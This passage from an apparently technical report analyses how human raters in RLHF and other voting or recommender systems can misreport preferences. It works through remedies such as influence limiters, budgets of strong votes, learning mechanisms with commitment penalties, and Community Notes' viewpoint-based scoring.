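| Comparisons | Raters and users face the same mix | Raters judge pairs that users rarely face |
| Deployment | The model picks each response about as often as raters do | The model picks the response with the highest score |
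| Labelling weights | The designer fixes them in advance | They depend on what raters report |

The condition on labels partly concerns what counts as a lie. In the example with differences of −1, −1 and +1, raters who label exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts pick A 42% of the time overall. If the third rater always picks A, the figure rises to 51% (own calculation). Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater in this position always gains by making his preferences look stronger. Here he does so just by picking the response he prefers every time, which most developers would call following the instructions. It counts as manipulation only under a theory that treats his occasional choice of B as part of an honest report. If those choices are mistakes that he can't detect, he may be unable to avoid them.

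Raters who are already consistent have little incentive to exaggerate. If a rater honestly picks his preferred response at least 95% of the time on every pair, exaggerating can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. With 100 equally weighted raters, this changes the pooled result by at most 0.05 percentage points (own calculation). Raters who are close to indifferent can exaggerate more but gain less from it.

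Raters have another reason to lie when the pairs they compare differ from the pairs users face. Suppose a rater mildly likes brevity and strongly likes caution (own example). He compares a brief, cautious response with a long, incautious one, and a brief, incautious response with a long, cautious one. If he were honest, he would choose the cautious response both times. But if users only face pairs that differ in length and not in caution, he gains by choosing the brief response both times, because this teaches the model to be brief. Developers can't completely avoid such mismatches. In online RLHF, each update changes the responses that users see next.

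How the developer uses the scores probably matters most. In the example with four responses, the rater who claims that C and D are better than B gains because the model always gives the response with the highest score. If the model instead chose one response over another as often as the raters did, the same lie would make it choose C and D over B more often, which he doesn't want.

Real models lie between these extremes. Developers usually control how strongly training pushes a model towards high-scoring responses. Suppose 60% of labels favour A over B, and the original model gives both equally often. At a strength of 1, in Halpern and colleagues' notation, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, and at a strength of 10 it gives A 98% of the time. At that higher strength, a change in the labels from 49% to 51% in favour of A raises A's probability from 40% to 60% (own calculations). With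 only two responses, raters still have no reason to vote against their preference, but with more responses, or features that many responses share, they can again gain by misreporting.

The weights must not depend on the raters' answers, but they can differ between raters and between queries. Weighting raters by accuracy breaks this condition, because a rater's answers then affect his future influence.

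Current systems seem closer to the manipulable case, since real raters are inconsistent and developers train models to score highly. A developer could move towards the strategyproof case by letting the model's answers vary in proportion to raters' preferences, but this works badly for some questions. If 10% of raters wanted the model to give instructions for something dangerous, the model would give them about 10% of the time.

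A majority vote on each query avoids this problem and is still strategyproof, but it ignores the minority. Many developers already replace the raters' labels with the majority label before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. But if they then train the model to pick the highest-scoring response, they are using Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that raters can manipulate that rule too when there are three or more responses.

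## Repeated decisions without payments: limits and budgets on influence

Under a weighted median, a rater gains nothing by exaggerating as long as his weight is fixed. But a learning system gives more weight to raters whose past reports were accurate, so a rater who wants to control later decisions has a reason to care about his accuracy score today.

Suppose three raters have equal weight, and their ideal points for how cautious a model should be are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A weighted median sorts the reports from lowest to highest and picks the first one at which the running total passes half of the total weight. If all three report their ideal points, the decision is 0.5. The third rater can't change this by exaggerating, but if his share of the total weight ever passes one half, the decision will be whatever he reports.

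Suppose the system now scores every report against whether customers liked a cautious response, using the quadratic loss and a learning rate of 0.1. The chance that they will like it is 90% in half the rounds and 10% in the other half, and the raters can tell which. If the third rater always reports 0.9, he forecasts badly and his share falls from 33% to about 25% in 34 rounds. If he reports the actual chance each round while the other two keep stating their ideal points, his share passes one half after about 34 rounds.

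Suppose he forecasts for 60 rounds and then starts reporting 0.9. He controls the decision for nearly 40 more rounds before his share drops below one half again. Over the whole run, the decision is on average about 0.30 from his ideal point, compared with 0.40 if he had reported that point from the beginning (own calculations).

So a rule that is strategyproof in every single round can still be manipulable over many. The third rater behaves like the patient enemy in Sobel's model of credibility, although his early reports are perfectly good forecasts. They just don't answer the question of what he wants. (If the first rater does the same, the two end up with equal weight, neither passes one half, and the decision is 0.5 again once they state their ideal points.)

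Fixing the weights in advance would solve the problem, as it does for random dictatorship, but then the system can't learn whom to trust.

### Asking for the forecast and the preference separately

A single number can't serve both as a scored belief and as a vote. The obvious repair is to ask two questions. Each rater forecasts the reference signal, which determines his weight, and separately states his ideal point, which goes into the weighted median. (The analysis under this heading is this report's own.)

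His stated ideal point then has no effect on his weight, so he has no reason to misstate it, at least if the others don't react to his past votes. He may still have reason to misreport his forecast, because extra weight in a median matters only when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a rater has 49.5% of the weight and cares only about the next decision. Everyone thinks the event has a probability of 0.5, and the others report 0.5. If he does too, all the shares stay the same and he is outvoted. Reporting 1 instead raises his share to 50.1%, a majority, if the event happens, and lowers it to 47.5% if it doesn't. He therefore reports 1, even though the scoring rule is proper, because that gives him a chance of deciding the outcome.

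The thresholds would disappear if the system drew one rater at random, with probability equal to his share, and used his ideal point. If the system also updates the shares directly, as Freeman and colleagues do, an honest forecast is best for a rater who looks one round ahead. This is because a larger loss moves some of his share to the others in fixed proportions, and he likes their ideal points no better than his own. The argument doesn't extend to raters who plan several rounds ahead.

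It also leaves open why a good forecaster should have more say over values. Someone who predicts customers' choices well has shown that he understands customers, which is a reason to trust his forecasts but hardly a reason to give his own preferences more weight. In online RLHF, a rater's vote also affects which responses customers see, so he may be able to vote for whatever makes his forecast come true.

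### Limiting harm to what a rater has already contributed

People with a stake in the result turned up early in recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other users' ratings. Around the news site Digg, a side market developed in which people could pay for high ratings of their articles. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a defence called the influence limiter. For each user who receives recommendations, it works like this:

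1. A rater's rating moves the prediction of whether the user will like an item.
2. The user later rates the item himself.
3. The system compares the prediction's error before and after the rater moved it, and adds the improvement to his balance or subtracts the damage.
4. On the next item, the system scales down his effect so that even the worst outcome can't cost more than his balance plus a small starting allowance.

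The allowance is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage he will accept from all of them. No account can ever do more than c/n of net damage, so an attacker with n accounts can't do more than c, however few honest raters there are.

With n = 100 and c = 1, each account gets an allowance of 0.01. Under quadratic loss, a newcomer can then move a prediction of 0.5 by only about 0.01. If he is right, the amount he can risk next time roughly doubles. After eight correct ratings of items that start at 0.5, he can move a prediction from 0.5 to 1. If the designer wants to withstand 1,000 accounts instead, the newcomer needs eleven correct ratings (own calculations).

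To provide this protection, the limiter therefore discards a little of every honest newcomer's information. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount lost from a genuine rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. They also prove that any equally robust system must, in the worst case, discard an amount of the same order, because an informed rater at first looks like someone guessing at random. It follows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

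A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly, which is the familiar result for people who want weight. But a rater who wants to promote one particular item can still use his influence to do so. After his eight correct ratings, the rater in the example can risk about 0.87. If he pushes an even prediction from 0.5 to 1, he loses 0.25 on average and keeps most of what he earned (own calculation). The limiter ensures that the harm he does never exceeds his earlier help by more than 0.01. However, it counts his help on the eight earlier items as full compensation for that harm, even if nobody cared about those items and the promoted one mattered.

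The damage bound also covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker may enter a rating that looks harmless now but misleads the system once other people's ratings arrive. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) allows for such attacks. It gives each participant a budget in a simulated prediction market, where participants profit only by improving on the current forecast and earn nothing by copying earlier reports. The paper bounds the regret relative to an algorithm that is told from the start which participants are honest. This regret bound assumes that honest participants' data are random draws from the true distribution, and that the system receives the distribution's true parameters after each item, which is more information than a single outcome would provide.

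The limiter can handle questions of taste because it scores raters against the later rating of the person who receives the recommendation, so a rater can be useful to one user but not to another. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for users who repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. Neither approach carries over easily to a language model that behaves the same way towards everyone, because a single decision has to serve users who would score the raters differently.

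### A budget of strong opinions

A system doesn't need scoring if it limits how often people can claim to care strongly. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) starts with two people choosing between two options. Each person prefers one option either slightly (by 1) or strongly (by 2), and the four combinations of option and strength are equally likely. When the two disagree, the decision should go to whoever cares more. But with only one decision, both would always claim to care strongly, so the best the system can do is let them vote and toss a coin if they disagree.

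Suppose they face K such decisions. Jackson and Sonnenschein require each person to claim each of the four preferences exactly K/4 times, and decide every case as if the claims were true. A person who exaggerates in one case therefore has to understate his preference in another. Swapping a strong preference for a weak one would make him more likely to win where he cares less, so he has no reason to do it. In this example, the two people's gain over a coin toss is about 17% larger if every case is decided correctly than if they vote (own calculation).

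The general theorem covers any number of people and any efficient target rule, meaning that no other rule could raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's. As the number of decisions K grows, the outcomes in every equilibrium approach those of the target rule, and the gain from collusion vanishes. The method doesn't require payments or comparisons of one person's utility with another's. Someone who reports as truthfully as the quota allows gets close to the utility he would have under the target rule, whatever the others do.

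The quota forces some lies because people's preferences don't match the expected frequencies exactly. About 32% of an honest person's claims have to be false with four decisions, about 7% with 100, and about 0.7% with 10,000 (own calculations). *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the original paper's bound on such lies, but the fraction still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, and the theorem still holds.

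The assumptions are harder to meet. Preferences must be independent across people and across decisions, but a rater's views on one political question usually predict his views on the next. The system must also know how often each preference occurs. Under a 20% quota on claims of strong preference, someone who feels strongly about half of all prompts has to understate some of his preferences, while someone with mild views can overstate some of his.

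*Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi, 2022) drops the requirement that the system know the frequencies. Items arrive one at a time, each goes to one person, and everyone must end up with a fixed fraction of the items. Suppose two people each get half, and their valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If every item goes to whoever values it more, each person gets an average value of 1/3 per round. If one of them instead reports 1 whenever his value is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, his average rises to 3/8, and total welfare falls from 2/3 to 5/8.

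The remedy is to compare each person's reports with everyone else's and stop allocating items if the two distributions differ too much. Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the most anyone can gain by lying over T rounds grows only slightly faster than √T, as does the honest participants' regret. But with the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of failure, the test can't flag anyone in roughly the first 20,000 rounds, and it would need about 86,000 to catch the liar in the example (own calculations). The test also assumes that everyone's valuations have the same distribution. An honest rater with unusual tastes would look like a liar, and everyone would then lose the remaining items.

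### Storable votes and ten strong labels

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes a simpler budget. Her main example is the European Central Bank's governing council. Each committee member receives one vote per meeting and can use it or save it for later. The option with more votes wins.

With two members, two meetings and preference strengths uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a member should use his vote in the first meeting only if his preference is stronger than 0.5, the average. If he cares less than that, the vote is worth more to him at the second meeting. Each member's expected benefit, measured against a coin toss, is then 12.5% higher than under ordinary voting (own calculation). Two members always gain, even if they choose the wrong threshold, provided they don't discount the second meeting. With more members, gains are not guaranteed, but Casella's analysis suggests that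 they are likely if the committee is large enough, preferences are not too polarised or there are enough meetings.

The best strategy with storable votes is difficult to calculate, but this mattered little in *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006). The subjects didn't play the equilibrium strategies, but they cast more votes on decisions they cared more about, and the group came very close to the predicted efficiency.

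A version in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) may be more convenient for raters. Each voter has a regular vote on every proposal plus one bonus vote to add to any one of them. Suppose a rater labels 50 prompts and can mark ten labels as strong, which makes them count three times. His labels have a total weight of 70 whichever ten he marks, so he can't gain influence by claiming that everything is important. If his preference strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and he marks the ten prompts he cares about most, those have an average strength of about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for all 50 (own calculations).

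He won't necessarily mark those ten, because he also has to consider where a strong label would make a difference. Suppose 20 other raters cast ordinary votes and the majority decides. If each is equally likely to vote either way, marking his label as strong changes the result 16% of the time. If each has a 70% chance of agreeing with him, that falls to 1.2%. He should therefore save his strong labels for close cases, unless he cares at least 13 times as much about a prompt where the others will probably agree with him (own calculation). His strong labels then depend on both how much he cares and how divided he thinks the others are. If each prompt is a separate decision, he still has no reason to vote for the response he likes less.

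Such a budget can help a permanent minority. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) studies how a minority can win occasionally by concentrating its votes on the issues it considers most important. Suppose three raters disagree with two others on all 50 prompts. With ordinary votes, the two never win. If the two put their strong labels on the same ten prompts and the three choose theirs at random, the two win about nine of those ten (own calculation).

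A rater who cares about only one topic benefits in the same way. If the political dispute from the earlier example comes up in one prompt out of 50, a strong label raises his share of the weight on that prompt from 20% to 43% when the other four cast ordinary votes (own calculation). The others get more influence elsewhere in return, which seems fair if the raters are meant to represent the public. But this system would be a bad way to find out whether an answer is true, because it would give the most weight to the people who most want a certain answer.

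A model generalises from the labels it is trained on, so ten strong labels on one topic may affect thousands of later responses. The decisions are then no longer separate, although all of these voting schemes assume that they are.

### Making lies costly while the system learns

A system may also need to learn which decision rule works best. *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a seller who sets a hidden price each day. Buyers report what the item is worth to them, and anyone whose report exceeds the price buys at that price. If there were only one day, buyers would do best to report honestly. But if the seller uses today's reports to set tomorrow's price, buyers can gain by reporting low values now, even if they sometimes miss out on the item as a result.

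Huh and Kandasamy's system uses Hedge to choose among the candidate rules, with a learning rate η small enough that one person's report hardly changes the probability of any rule in a later round. This limit on influence is a weak form of differential privacy, the standard mathematical bound on how much one person's data can affect a result. In each round, the system also runs a commitment mechanism with probability λ. This mechanism usually makes poor decisions, but it ensures that lying causes an immediate loss of at least β in expected utility for the person who lies.

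With utilities between −1 and 1, a lie can gain at most 16η in each later round. If α measures how many future rounds a participant effectively cares about, then honesty is best whenever

λβ ≥ 16ηα.

The left side is the least a participant can lose now by lying, and the right side is the most he can gain later from the lie. The proof works backwards from the last lie he tells. Telling the truth instead can't make him worse off, and the same then applies to the lie before it.

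This makes honesty a Nash equilibrium, in which each person does best by being honest if everyone else is. The equilibrium holds even if people know the whole history of reports. But it is weaker than strategyproofness and doesn't rule out lies that a group plans together.

In one application, a local government places two or more mobile clinics along a street each day, and residents report where they are. The government uses these reports to learn which locations keep the average distance to a clinic low. A resident at point 0.6 on the street might claim to be at 0.9 so that future clinics are placed further to the right. The commitment mechanism picks two neighbouring points at random, puts clinics at both, and lets each resident use only the clinic nearest to his reported location. If it picks 0.6 and 0.7, the resident who claimed to be at 0.9 has to walk to the clinic at 0.7 instead of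 using the one at 0.6.

With possible locations 0.1 apart, even the smallest lie has a one in ten chance of leaving him 0.1 worse off, so β is at least 0.01, which is a weak penalty. If residents care equally about 100 visits, the theorem's formulas require the government to run the commitment mechanism every day unless the programme lasts more than about 256 million days. With only three possible locations, the figure is about 410,000 days (own calculations). Other settings would do somewhat better, but the method suits systems with very many rounds and participants who each appear in few of them.

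If α grows like T^h, regret grows like T^((1+h)/2). That is √T if people care about a fixed number of rounds and T^(3/4) if they care about √T of them. If someone cares equally about all T rounds, the rate becomes linear in T, so there is no longer a useful guarantee.

Huh and Kandasamy show that in the pricing example this is unavoidable. Suppose an honest buyer values the item at 1/2 in every round, so the best fixed price would earn T/2, and the seller earns R from him in total. A buyer who values the item at 1 could imitate him and keep at least R. To make her honest, the seller has to leave her at least that much, so he earns at most T − R from her instead of T. The seller's regret is T/2 − R with the first buyer and at least R with the second, so one of these must be at least T/4.

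A developer using this method for RLHF would need a penalty that raters feel immediately. One possibility is to occasionally give a rater an assistant that follows only his own reported preferences. A user who had exaggerated his preference for short answers would then get answers that were too short for him. But this would not penalize a hired annotator who never uses the product, or an activist who cares only about how the model treats other people (own analysis).

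### Community Notes

Community Notes, a large system on the social network X, lets users write notes that add context to posts and rate whether other users' notes are helpful. Many raters presumably care which notes appear, especially under political posts. They also have a reputation to protect, because users earn the right to write notes by rating notes in line with the system's eventual decisions, and the core scoring method excludes raters who depart from those decisions too often.

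The system scores raters against its own verdicts, so a rater with a good record has shown that he can predict which notes will pass. He can build that record on notes he doesn't care about.

Under simple majority voting, the larger political camp could easily control the notes. The core method therefore estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. It attributes part of each rating to how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, and judges the note by the support that remains. Suppose all 90 raters on one side approve of a note and all ten on the other side reject it. Its overall approval rate is 90%, but a straight line through the two sides' approval rates gives 50% at the midpoint between their viewpoints, so the note looks divisive.

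This protects the smaller side, but it also gives each of its members much more influence. If five of the ten secretly support the larger side, have spent months rating like their opponents, and now approve of the note, its plain approval rate rises from 90% to 95%, but the midpoint rises from 50% to 75%. (These are our own calculations using a simplified version of the method. The full version also adjusts for how generous each rater is.) It would be hard to tell from the ratings how many people do this, because someone who successfully poses as an opponent leaves the same record as a real opponent who was persuaded by the note.
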